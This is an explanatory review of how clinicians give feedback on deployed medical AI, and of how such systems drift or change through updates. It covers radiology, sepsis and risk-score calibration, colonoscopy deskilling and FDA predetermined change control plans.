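Sporsem and colleagues base their interpretation on Tim Miller's idea of *evaluative AI*, in which software presents evidence for and against several possibilities and leaves the decision to the user. They propose that developers specify from the start how users can check an output against their own assessment. This checking takes time, so the software may not speed up work as much as a hospital hoped when buying it.

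### Marking errors while reading X-rays

Radiologists in Thailand described a similar way of working. For *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts about software that detects abnormalities on chest X-rays. The radiologists had each used such software daily for four years and read about 31 chest X-rays a day. Several said they look at the film, form a preliminary diagnosis, consult the software, and return to the film to check any differences. Many wanted the software's marks to stay hidden until they chose to see them.

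This order of work could also keep the software from influencing feedback, but only if the program records the preliminary diagnosis before it shows the output.

The radiologists considered a way to report errors essential. They wanted to mark an output as right or wrong, show where the error was and add an optional short comment within the program they use to read images. They were especially annoyed by repeated false alarms about things any radiologist would recognise, such as a nipple shadow or a heart monitor wire. With use, they had learned which findings the software often got wrong, and they checked those more carefully. A software update could make this knowledge outdated, but these radiologists would be well placed to notice that the errors had changed.

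The AI experts doubted that right-or-wrong signals would be enough to improve a model. They wanted experienced doctors to identify the type of error, the part of the body and the likely cause. An example shows why. Suppose the software reports pneumonia and the radiologist clicks "wrong". She might mean any of the following:

- the shadow is a nipple
- the shadow is real but looks like tuberculosis
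- the patient has pneumonia, but the software marked the wrong lung
- the shadow is an old scar that she recognises from last year's film

Each error needs a different correction. If developers relabel all four films "no pneumonia", the model will learn nothing about tuberculosis from the second film, and the third label will be false. The fourth correction depends on a film that the model never received.

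More detailed feedback takes longer, however. A ten-second comment on each of 31 films would add about five minutes to a radiologist's day. One AI expert pointed out that one extra click becomes a hundred when a doctor repeats a task a hundred times. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong suggest one click to accept or reject an output, with the location and comment optional. This seems a sensible compromise, though developers would still need someone to examine a sample of the unexplained rejections.

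Even if radiologists marked mistakes in detail, they would mark only the ones they notice, and the mistakes that annoyed them most were obvious. Researchers would need records from live systems, not interviews, to learn whether people would keep using the buttons they ask for.

The interviews lasted 20 to 30 minutes. Each radiologist talked about the systems they had used rather than a shared example, so some apparent differences of opinion may be differences between products.

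### Disagreement about good explanations

Clinicians differ over what an explanation should contain, partly according to experience. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (Ketabi, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 46 radiologists and trainees from hospitals in one metropolitan area. The table compares the 20 trainees with the senior radiologists, who had more than ten years' experience and made up about 30% of the sample.

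| What would make a model explainable | Trainees | Senior radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| It bases predictions on relevant image features | 70% | 86% |
| It provides heat maps | 65% | 79% |
| It uses standard radiology terms and scores | 0% | 86% |

One standard score is BI-RADS, which radiologists use to report how suspicious a breast image looks. Trainees learn these systems too, so it is surprising that none chose this option. Both groups were small, so another survey should confirm the result before developers design separate screens for each.

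Counterfactual explanations were the least popular option, chosen by 33% of participants. Clinicians may not want the kind of explanation that would best prepare them for a counterfactual simulation test.

Preferences were different again for models that use text. Hou and Wang (2025) showed 32 American clinicians, 78% of them nurses, four ways to explain a model's prediction of death in hospital, in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*. The model based its predictions on the notes doctors write when admitting a patient to intensive care.

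| Explanation | What the clinician sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text reasons | Reasons for and against the prediction, written by the language model GPT-4 | Ranked first by 15 people |
| LIME | Highlighted words that change the prediction when a program removes or alters them | Ranked first by 12 people |
| Similar patients | The three most similar past patients with the predicted outcome | Least preferred for use in real care |
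| Attention | Highlighted words to which the model gave most weight internally | Ranked first by nobody |

Many participants complained that the attention method highlighted irrelevant words, including "of" and "with". Preferences also depended on the time available. One participant said that highlighted words save time in intensive care, but that written reasons would give more depth when there was less hurry. Although the similar patients ranked low, more participants said that these examples increased trust than said so of either kind of highlighting.

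The Thai radiologists disagreed among themselves as well. Most wanted both a heat map and a confidence level, but one said she was mainly interested in the heat map. Some asked for written reasons, while others found long text irritating. Several AI experts wanted to add details of the training data, which the radiologists mentioned less. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong propose showing the finding, its location and the software's confidence first, with further details on request.

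Extra detail can take more time to review, even when clinicians like it. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong cite a usability test of another chest X-ray system, in which radiologists took 14 seconds longer per report with the software, mostly because they were examining heat maps, though the increase was not statistically significant. At 31 films a day, this would add about seven minutes. Radiologists in the same test were unsure how to interpret the confidence values, so clinicians may need an explanation even for a number they ask for.

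### Why a preferred explanation can mislead

GPT-4 wrote the most popular explanation in the mortality survey. It received the patient's notes and the predicted outcome, and gave plausible reasons for and against that outcome, but it had no access to how the prediction model had used the notes. Participants found the attention weights, which came from inside the prediction model, the least reasonable of the four explanations.

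This matters most after an update. Suppose an old version bases its prediction that a patient will die on her age and a cardiac arrest, and a new version bases the same prediction on the mention of a particular ward in her notes. GPT-4 would receive the same notes and prediction, so it would probably write much the same reasons. Clinicians would still see a sensible explanation, with no sign of the change. LIME tests the prediction model itself, so its highlights might move to the name of the ward.

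Hou and Wang acknowledge that researchers question whether explanations produced by a separate model are faithful. They checked their examples beforehand and removed obvious errors, and each participant saw only one example of each method. Their survey therefore shows which explanations clinicians find clear and reasonable, but not whether those clinicians would notice a wrong prediction. Explanations have often failed to help with that in controlled experiments.

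People may also act differently from how they answer general questions. In the survey by Ketabi and colleagues, 42 of the 46 participants said they could not trust a model without explainability. Yet most also said an unexplained model could have a place in their work if it consistently performed as well as a radiologist. These answers do not strictly contradict each other, because a doctor can use a tool without fully trusting it. But a developer who asked only one of the two questions might conclude either that explanations are indispensable or that they can be left out, depending on the question.

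Participants in that survey also said that knowing how developers prepared the data and trained the model would make it more explainable. The Norwegian clinicians, who were looking at predictions for real infants, did not ask for such details. The groups and their tasks differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but a questionnaire's list of options can prompt people to choose information they would not look for at work.

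Self-report is much better evidence about obstacles. If radiologists say that a screen is cluttered, that a confidence value is unclear or that reporting an error takes too long, developers have good reason to believe them. Participants in the survey by Ketabi and colleagues also listed the ability to give feedback and adjust predictions among the features that would make a model more explainable and trustworthy. Developers can act on such answers if they then test separately whether the changes help doctors predict the model's errors.

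### Physicians as testers of local settings

Some physicians give feedback by adjusting a system after it arrives. *Who moved my scan?* (Raz, Inbar and colleagues, 2025) describes early users as the "AI's QA testers". They check its quality by finding out where the software is good enough and where its factory settings produce too many alerts. Suppliers sometimes appoint a "champion" among the staff to help with this. The article calls the general attitude "use first, trust later".

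This work can teach physicians a great deal about a system, because they see how its alerts change with its settings. But they see some effects more easily than others. Suppose the factory setting produces alerts for 80 of 1,000 brain scans, and ten of those 80 patients have had a stroke. Physicians raise the threshold, which leaves 40 alerts, nine of them for strokes. They will immediately notice that false alarms have fallen from 70 to 31. They may not notice the missed stroke for some time, and might not connect it with the new setting. A hospital therefore needs to count missed cases as well as complaints about alerts.

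The testers' knowledge also has to reach everyone else, because a doctor who joins the hospital a year later sees only the adjusted system. Raz and colleagues call for more systematic monitoring of such local adjustments and want hospitals to report what they learn to developers.

They also describe limits on what staff will let software record. Teams readily used it for tasks with a fixed protocol, such as stroke alerts, but might avoid a chat function that would document conversations between clinicians. Doctors often explain their doubts about an output in these conversations, so developers may never receive some of the most useful feedback.

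Raz and colleagues question whether physicians distrust AI because it lacks explanations. They argue that busy clinicians often care more about accuracy and efficiency, although this could change if doctors needed explanations to defend themselves in court. Their perspective piece draws on continuing observation in hospitals. They do not report how many physicians they spoke to or observed, so the article is better evidence that this kind of testing happens than of how common it is.

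### Looking for a study of the full loop

To show that the full loop works, researchers would have to follow it over time in a deployed system. The most relevant review, *Advances in Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence for Healthcare* (Das, Adams and colleagues, 2026), searched for systems that take clinicians' input after deployment. It found 3,012 unique records published from 2020 to June 2025, and 15 studies met its criteria.

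The review's summary table lists each study's setting, the kind of input clinicians gave and how the researchers evaluated the system.

| Requirement | Studies that meet it, according to the table |
|---|---|
| In routine clinical use | None clearly |
| Clinicians' input used to retrain the model | 5, or possibly 6 |
| Test of clinicians' understanding | None listed |
| Follow-up over time | None listed |

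The deployment setting column lists datasets, recordings or images for 12 of the 15 studies. For the other three, it lists a hospital in Stony Brook, 11 Danish hospitals and a nutrition adviser for the public. The table does not show that any of these systems was part of routine care. Das and colleagues class the Stony Brook study, which predicted survival and kidney injury in COVID-19 patients, as retraining after deployment, but they describe the clinicians as contributing during development.

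They class five studies as retraining and ten as override, in which a clinician can reject an output but the model stays the same. One of the ten, on heart disease, is labelled "clinician-guided retraining", so the retraining count could be six. Thirteen studies measure predictive performance, such as accuracy or AUC. The nutrition study reports a success rate, and another study measured how faithfully its explanations matched the model. None of these metrics measures comprehensibility.

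According to this table, none of the 15 studies completed the full loop. The original papers may contain tests that the table leaves out, and the search would have missed anything published after June 2025. Das and colleagues conclude that rigorous forward-looking studies in real clinics are lacking.

Das and colleagues use "closed loop" in a narrower sense for their own proposal, which they have not yet tested in practice. The model's learned weights would stay fixed while clinicians adjust its inputs, its outputs or a few permitted settings, such as the alert threshold. This would avoid the delay and risk of retraining, and a doctor could correct a bad output immediately. But if one doctor changes a threshold that her colleagues also rely on, they may face update opacity even though nobody has retrained the model. Das and colleagues recommend limits on such adjustments and a log of every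 change.

The Norwegian team observed clinicians' reactions, changed the software and tried it again with the next infant. This completed more of the loop than the review's table shows for any of its 15 studies, although only for the display. The team could have added the missing test by asking the clinicians to watch each video first and mark the seconds where they expected the software to report a high risk. If those guesses had improved from the third infant to the ninth, the clinicians would have been learning how the model behaves. The team could then have repeated the exercise after the first retraining to see how much of that knowledge was still correct.

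## Observations of deployed systems as practice and software change

The Norwegian developers could follow every prediction because they tested their software on only nine infants. Large systems run for years with nobody watching clinicians use them, but they leave records of predictions, outcomes and missing data. Researchers can use these records to find out how and why a deployed model's performance changed, and how long the change went unnoticed.

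### A risk score for five million veterans

Every week, the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) calculates a Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score for more than 5 million people. The score estimates the chance that a veteran will be hospitalized or die within 90 days, and several VA offices use it to track high-risk patients. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) examined a version trained on 2016 records and in use since January 2019.

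The VA converts each predicted risk into a percentile, so about a tenth of veterans always score 90 or more. Of the veterans in this group in December 2016, 18.3% were hospitalized or died within 90 days, compared with 14.3% of those in the group in December 2020. Kolla and colleagues estimate that this change added 18,288 false positives.

The table gives the percentage of veterans who were hospitalized or died within 90 days. Some of the figures are calculated from the study's published counts.

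| Score from December | All veterans | Marked high-risk | Not marked | Share of all these events that fell in the marked group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.8% | 18.3% | 2.2% | 48% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 2.3% | 47% |
| 2019 | 3.1% | 15.7% | 1.7% | 50% |
| 2020 | 3.0% | 14.3% | 1.7% | 48% |

The last column hardly changed, so the score picked out high-risk veterans about as well in 2020 as in 2016. But the number of veterans who entered hospital or died did change. A doctor would still have had roughly the right idea of who was at higher risk, but her idea of how high that risk was would have become outdated. Liberski and colleagues found much the same in Polish intensive care.

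Kolla and colleagues associate the decline with the COVID-19 pandemic, but it seems to have begun earlier, judging from their own counts. About two-thirds of it occurred between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019, whose 90-day follow-up ended in March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning to disrupt American hospitals. The study's two shorter comparisons, 2016 with 2018 and 2019 with 2020, both leave out this drop. Successful care, which can look like decay in a model, probably doesn't explain the drop either, because the rate fell proportionally more among veterans whom the score had not marked. Perhaps more veterans went to hospitals outside the VA, or staff began to record admissions differently.

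The team also looked for causes among the model's inputs. Nineteen, including telehealth use, office visits and some laboratory results, had either shifted noticeably or had both a strong effect and a shifted distribution. When the researchers retrained the model without the inputs they had linked to drift, its performance declined just as much, so a list of changed inputs is a poor guide to what has gone wrong.

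The researchers did not begin their analysis until January 2023, almost three years after the first low figures could have been calculated. In the meantime, the VA could have misread quality measures such as the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care. That share is harder to interpret when fewer of the veterans labeled high-risk are seriously ill.

### Missing and late data

Early in the pandemic, a widely used sepsis model began to issue more alerts, and Kolla and colleagues say this probably disrupted care. They suggest the model may have become less reliable because hospital patients were sicker and more of them died. A newer study suggests that a sepsis model's performance can also decline without such a shock.

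*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models, their thresholds or their intended use during that time. The table gives the AUC, which measures ranking, and the calibration slope, which should be 1.

| System | AUC before release | AUC, first six months | AUC, later | Slope before release | Slope, first six months | Slope, later |
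|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk estimated from CT and MRI scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A slope below 1 means that the model exaggerates the differences in risk between patients. At a slope of 0.69, two patients whose predicted odds of sepsis differ tenfold have real odds that differ only about fivefold. In the first two systems, the slope had clearly fallen within six months while the AUC had barely moved, so a hospital that checked only the AUC would have missed the problem. The scan model's ranking of patients, however, got worse early on.

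Kopanitsa found that the slope fell most when more inputs were missing or late. In the sepsis model, the slope was linked far more strongly to missing inputs than to changes in patients' age and other characteristics (standardised coefficients of −0.38 and −0.04). The missing inputs were often recent vital signs, pending laboratory results, or unfinished forms. A model may have learned that a missing test means a healthier patient, as in the emergency department study by Siddappa and colleagues. If the laboratory then becomes slower, the same tests will also be missing for seriously ill patients.

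A doctor could easily misunderstand a score that looks the same whether or not a laboratory result has arrived. Marking the missing inputs beside the score would probably help more than another chart of SHAP values.

The evidence has limits, starting with its scale, as one author studied four anonymous systems. Missing data and calibration both worsened over the same months, but this does not show that one caused the other. Ward teams also acted on the intensive-care scores, and if they prevented some transfers, part of that model's apparent decline reflects successful intervention rather than worse prediction. Kopanitsa excluded systems that the organisation had retrained or adjusted, so the study cannot show how staff respond when they notice a problem.

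### Watching the inputs

Missing data are visible as soon as a model makes a prediction. Outcomes take longer: 3 to 14 days for the sepsis model and 2 to 8 weeks for the diagnostic model. Some organisations therefore monitor a model's inputs as well.

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a case at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation that uses a model to decide which patients with chronic illness nurses should contact first. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring program detected a shift in the recorded values of lactate dehydrogenase, a blood test for tissue damage. The team then ran the model on records from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the shift. The paper implies that the shift had little effect on the risk scores. According to the paper, a similar shift in a more important input could have changed them.

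This alarm worked without waiting for patients to fall ill. It would not have caught a change like the one in Southampton, where dexamethasone lowered the risk associated with the same blood results. To detect that kind of change, a hospital needs data on patient outcomes and clinicians who can report that treatment has changed.

Many suppliers may not be looking for changes in practice or software. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. The published cases therefore probably come from organisations that monitor their models unusually well.

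Models do not necessarily decay. One much-quoted study found that performance declined in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that these combinations came from several fields, so the figure does not estimate how many pathology tools will get worse. The paper advises departments to investigate the cause of a change before retraining, because a faulty scanner, for example, needs repair rather than a new model.

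### Complaints and overrides

In Kopanitsa's study, the rate at which staff acknowledged or overrode alerts had no clear link with calibration in either of the two systems that recorded it, although clinicians might notice a failing model before statistical checks reveal the problem. Doctors see one patient at a time, and a predicted risk of 30% looks much like one of 20%. Overrides are likely to be more useful for finding errors that a doctor can recognise in a single case.

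A useful record of a revision would include what users reported, what the developers changed, who checked the result and whether doctors were told. In *CLARITY*, Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues (2025) report some of this for a Russian triage system. The system, also called CLARITY, asks patients about their symptoms, suggests possible diagnoses and refers them to a specialist. It uses a language model called GigaChat within a fixed sequence of steps. In a two-month trial on a national telehealth platform, it handled 55,856 conversations.

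In an earlier trial, 31% of users said CLARITY asked too few questions. The developers planned for clinicians and product specialists to review a sample of these conversations in late 2025, looking for causes such as a module that stops the questions too soon. The developers would use the findings in the next version. They want more than 85% of users to be satisfied with the number of questions. That target is risky on its own, because users might be happier with a longer conversation even if it leads to the same wrong referral.

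Clinical staff had more direct influence on CLARITY's emergency alerts. Each alert requires a review by an on-call doctor and may lead to an ambulance dispatch, so staff chose a threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate below 2%. At this setting, the system detects 49% of emergencies, and 72% of its alerts are correct. If 70 of every 1,000 conversations involve an emergency, CLARITY detects about 34, misses about 36 and raises about 13 false alarms.

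Shaposhnikov and colleagues say that greater sensitivity would double the number of alerts and overwhelm staff, and that all users also see a standard list of warning signs. But the doctors who chose this threshold, like physicians who adjust stroke alerts, will notice false alarms more readily than missed emergencies.

The developers are working on a replacement that first selects cases more broadly, then prompts the language model three times to judge whether each one is urgent. They intend to check any change against the same expert-labelled cases, and a governance board will consider the effect on workload. Their published plan does not mention telling the on-call doctors, who may have learned that about seven in ten alerts are real and would need to know if the new version changed that proportion.

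Hospitals can also ask staff about problems instead of waiting for complaints. Monnaka, Andrade-Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, propose a road map that ends with a pilot test and changes based on users' feedback. Their hospital in São Paulo already holds open meetings with staff about each stage of radiology work to decide which tools it needs. Similar meetings after installation could reveal faults that no single radiologist would bother to report.

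### How few outputs receive feedback

Language models that write notes or answer questions produce far more text than anyone can check. CLARITY's developers validated the system using 2,500 of its conversations, about 4.5%, which experts had annotated. In the earlier trial, 18.2% of users found the consultation fully useful and 54.5% found it partly useful. Patients can judge whether a conversation was friendly or helpful, but few could say whether a neurologist was the right specialist.

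Digital Health Insights' *Hospitals ditching “set it, forget it” AI tools* (2025) describes a larger deployment at the Cleveland Clinic, where 4,000 physicians have access to a note-writing tool from Ambience Healthcare. The article says that the tool learns from each consultation, but it does not say how many notes physicians correct or who tests the tool after it learns.

Optional ratings are a biased sample because people choose which outputs to rate. Suppose a tool drafts 1,000 notes a week, 100 of which contain a serious error. Doctors mark 20 of the faulty notes as bad and 18 of the sound ones as good. They have then rated 3.8% of the notes and marked 53% of those as bad, although 10% of all the notes are faulty.

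Now suppose an update raises the number of faulty notes to 150 but makes the errors harder to spot. Doctors mark 9 of the faulty notes as bad and 17 of the others as good. The share of bad ratings falls to 35%, so the tool appears to have improved even though the number of faulty notes has risen by half.

A random sample avoids this problem. If clinicians checked randomly chosen notes against recordings of the consultations, they would need about 700 notes from each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 15%. At five minutes a note, that is 58 hours per version. A hospital could do this for a major update but could hardly do it for a tool that changes every week.

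Li (2026), in *A Framework for Automatic Failure Mining and Continuous Improvement*, notes that AI services sold to healthcare organisations often receive little direct feedback. Li tested a program that picked out probably wrong answers to questions about patient records without seeing the correct ones. Training models on the correct answers to the selected questions reliably helped, and the share of exact answers from the best of three models rose from 7.2% to 15.3%. Training on the program's own guesses about which answer was better did not reliably help.

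This suggests that software can help decide which outputs an expert should review but cannot yet replace the expert. Li simulated a single round of use with stored data, and even the improved model made far too many errors for use on a ward.

### When a supplier changes the model

A hospital that rents a language model can receive updates it didn't request. The supplier may replace the underlying model or edit the hidden instructions that control what the model includes and how it phrases it. For example, a note-writing tool might stop listing symptoms that the patient denied. A doctor who relied on seeing those symptoms listed might then assume that nobody had asked about them.

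CLARITY's emergency detector combines the words in a patient's messages with GigaChat's yes-or-no answer on whether the condition is critical. If a new version of GigaChat answered "yes" more often for the same messages, on-call doctors would receive more alerts, even if the detector's weights and threshold stayed the same. Shaposhnikov and colleagues say their design could work with other language models, but they obtained all their results with GigaChat as it ran in the live service.

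It is hard to tell how often this happens in hospitals. A hospital that receives no notice of an update and runs no test of its own has nothing to report, so a lack of public cases would not mean that such updates are rare. In a related case, an update to mammography machines, not to the AI, tripled an AI system's recalls.

*High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that every update have a version number, a person responsible for approving it, a record of what happened and a way to return to the previous version. It also recommends that departments assess changes to scanners and other software that supply a model's data. These steps depend on the hospital knowing about each change.

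A hospital could check for changes in its note-writing tool by keeping a fixed set of cases. It might store 100 consultations with the patients' consent, run them through the tool every week and count how often the notes omit a drug allergy or add an unsupported diagnosis. Language models can give different answers to the same input, so staff would need to run each case several times at the start to learn how much variation is normal. A jump in errors beyond that range would justify calling the supplier and warning doctors.

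### Why CLARITY does not learn from its users

CLARITY's developers decided not to let the live system update itself, and gave three reasons. Medical AI has to pass strict validation before its algorithms change, which in their view rules out real-time updates. Learning from patients' conversations raises privacy concerns. A system that changes unpredictably could also undermine confidence in clinical decisions.

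The last reason resembles Hatherley's argument about update opacity. The developers are instead building a process for the system to learn offline from batches of conversations. It would use anonymised data from patients who had given explicit consent, add statistical noise to protect individuals, and require clinical validation before each release. Doctors would still need to know what had changed in each new version.

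Digital Health Insights takes the opposite view, quoting researchers who favour "dynamic deployments" that continually learn from new data. It argues that freezing a language model wastes its ability to adapt, and it recommends starting with note-writing tools because they produce clear feedback. Jeong and colleagues' work gives reason to doubt that recommendation, because a tool that learned from every edit could learn to invent facts.

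Because CLARITY does not learn during deployment, it will keep missing about half of emergencies until its developers release a better detector. Freezing a system does not necessarily make it understandable either. Shaposhnikov and colleagues acknowledge that users cannot fully inspect the language model's reasoning and that nobody has audited its explanations for factual accuracy.

CLARITY may change over time even if no one retrains a model. When a conversation closely resembles one in its store of past dialogues, the system reuses the questions it asked before. If new conversations enter that store, patients could get different questions.

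### Endoscopists before and after AI

So far, doctors have been the ones who notice that software has changed, but their own judgement may change too. Scientific American reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Evidence of such skill loss is scarce, and the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence in only one study.

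That study, by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, concerned colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. Its main measure was the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025) summarises the design in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced software in late 2021 that highlights possible growths on the screen. The centres then used it in some examinations but not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

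The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) and remained after adjustment for factors including patients' age and sex. One possible explanation is that doctors who get used to waiting for a highlighted box might search less actively when there is none. In an earlier experiment, people's eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on.

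The study was observational, and other things changed in the same months. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Zhou notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find. It is also unclear whether all the later patients without AI were randomly assigned. Michigan Public reports the objection that patients' ages may have differed, but the study adjusted for age, which partly answers it.

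The examinations with AI give another reason for caution. The Hospitalist reports that doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients. Across all 1,382 later examinations, with and without AI, the rate was 24.0%, lower than before the centres had AI, although randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients would explain lower detection in both later groups, whereas a loss of skill would mainly explain it in the group without AI. However, the differences between the AI group and each of the other two groups are small enough to be due to chance, so this is only a hint.

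Any loss may also have been limited to less dangerous growths. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination was almost the same in the two periods, and doctors found six cancers before and eight after.

### What happened when the software was removed

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 mm.

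| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither the inexperienced nor the experienced group differed significantly from its starting point once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the experienced doctors got better and three got worse.

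Doctors in the Polish study worked without AI on some days and with it on others, while those in the Norwegian study had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' loss may be temporary and end once doctors stop using the software. If so, the loss would matter most where hospitals use AI for some patients but not others.

The Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss. For experienced doctors, the uncertainty range includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the fall in Poland. Some inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and the many months of practice they had gained by then could have hidden a loss. Pedersen and colleagues cite a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady over three years, but practice could have hidden a loss there too.

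### Doctors as a moving standard

Hospitals often judge software by comparing it with doctors. Suppose a program finds adenomas in 25% of patients. It looks worse than the Polish doctors at their earlier rate of 28.4% but better than them at their later rate of 22.4%, although the program is the same. If the later rate reflects a loss of skill caused by using the software, a developer could pass the test more easily because of that loss.

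Overlooked growths would also enter the training data as normal bowel. Asking doctors to record their own answer before they see the AI's would not fully prevent this. It would stop the AI's answer from influencing that judgement directly, but would not remove the influence of habits doctors have formed over months of using the software.

Doctors' judgement also changes for good reasons, as when dexamethasone made severe inflammation less dangerous. When doctors and software agree less often, the cause may therefore be a worse model, better or worse judgement by doctors, or a new treatment.

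Stored cases with well-established answers could help show whether doctors have lost skill or something else has changed. For colonoscopy, a hospital could keep videos that several experts have examined frame by frame, and ask its doctors to read a few of them without AI every six months. If their results on the same videos got worse, the hospital would have reason to suspect a loss of skill. If the results held steady while disagreements with the software increased, the hospital should look first at the software, the patients or the treatment. Experts would have to review the answers whenever medical knowledge changed, and doctors would need new videos of similar difficulty so that they could not answer from memory.

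## What regulators require before an update, and what device records show

Hospitals can test their doctors and software only after a new version arrives, but regulators can act earlier because companies need permission to sell many kinds of medical AI. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much of the software used in diagnosis and treatment as medical devices. A company must generally apply again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, as retraining a model often could.

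Seeking FDA approval for every retraining would be slow, and doctors would use an outdated model in the meantime. So in December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

### Approving changes in advance

The current guidance on these plans is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), published in August of that year. A plan has three parts:

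- The description of modifications lists each planned change and how often updates may occur. It also specifies whether software or people will make the changes, and whether they will apply everywhere or only at certain hospitals.
- The modification protocol sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, with pass marks fixed beforehand.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination.

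The company submits the plan with its application to sell the device. After authorisation, it can make the listed changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan exactly (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

An earlier edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), illustrates the limits with invented devices.

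| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining to reduce false alarms while sensitivity stays within an agreed margin | A claim that the monitor predicts instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on more smartphones whose cameras meet a set standard | Use of heat-sensing cameras, or a version for patients |
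| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, but with a different method of establishing the right answers |
| Software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on X-rays | Retraining to raise sensitivity | Detection of collapsed lungs |

The rule is strict enough that, in the ventilator example, the company has to apply again for a change its plan lists because it could not follow the planned method. The guidance is not binding, but a company that departs from an authorised plan will generally be breaking the law if it sells the changed device.

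### From a radiologist's correction to a new version

Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures on X-rays, and radiologists keep marking fractures it has missed. The company's plan allows it to retrain the model up to twice a year to raise sensitivity, once hospitals have sent in 1,000 corrected films. (The product and its figures are invented, but the steps follow the FDA's recommendations.)

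The corrections alone would be poor training data, because they include only the errors that someone noticed. The FDA wants data that represent the patients and hospitals the device is meant for, so the company also collects ordinary films. It takes its test films from other hospitals and keeps them away from the developers.

A radiologist's click does not establish the right answer either. The FDA asks how many clinicians will judge each case, what they will see, and how the company will settle disagreements. In the 2024 edition, it also asks whether errors in these reference answers are independent of the device's errors. Radiologists who saw the software's answer first would tend to repeat its errors, which is how doctors' corrections disappear in a feedback loop. The company therefore has three radiologists read each film without the software's marks.

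The FDA also asks how the data will stay relevant as clinical practice changes, and whether the company will remove obsolete records. A company that retrained a COVID-19 risk score in late 2020 would have needed to explain what it would do with records of patients treated before dexamethasone was used for the disease.

Under the plan, the new fracture model must find significantly more fractures than the original, and its specificity must be no more than 3 percentage points lower. The company tests both versions on 2,000 films.

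| Test films | Original version correct | New version correct |
|---|---|---|
| 350 adults with a fracture | 295 (84%) | 320 (91%) |
| 50 children with a fracture | 45 (90%) | 40 (80%) |
| All 400 patients with a fracture | 340 (85%) | 360 (90%) |
| 1,600 patients without a fracture | 1,440 (90%) | 1,424 (89%) |

The update passes, but it misses ten of the children's fractures where the original missed five. The FDA asks companies which high-risk groups need separate evaluation, so a careful company would plan one for children. Even then, a difference of five films among 50 children could easily be due to chance, so a significance test would probably not stop the release. The company would need more films of children, or a rule that halts any update whose sensitivity in children falls by more than a set amount.

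The FDA recommends comparing each new version of a device with both the original and the last modified version. This helps prevent a problem seen in simulations, where performance slowly declined over successive approvals.

If an update fails testing, the company has to record the failure and withhold the update. It can test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that this exception was new in the final guidance of December 2024. Companies could misuse it, because a model that is tested often enough may eventually pass by luck. The FDA therefore asks how companies will prevent bias when they reuse test films.

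### Notice, monitoring and rollback

When the company releases the new version, it updates the *labelling*, which includes the instructions for use. According to Brown and Szewczyk, the labelling should summarise the change, the inputs and outputs it affects, and the evidence that supports it. The company might tell users through release notes or a version history.

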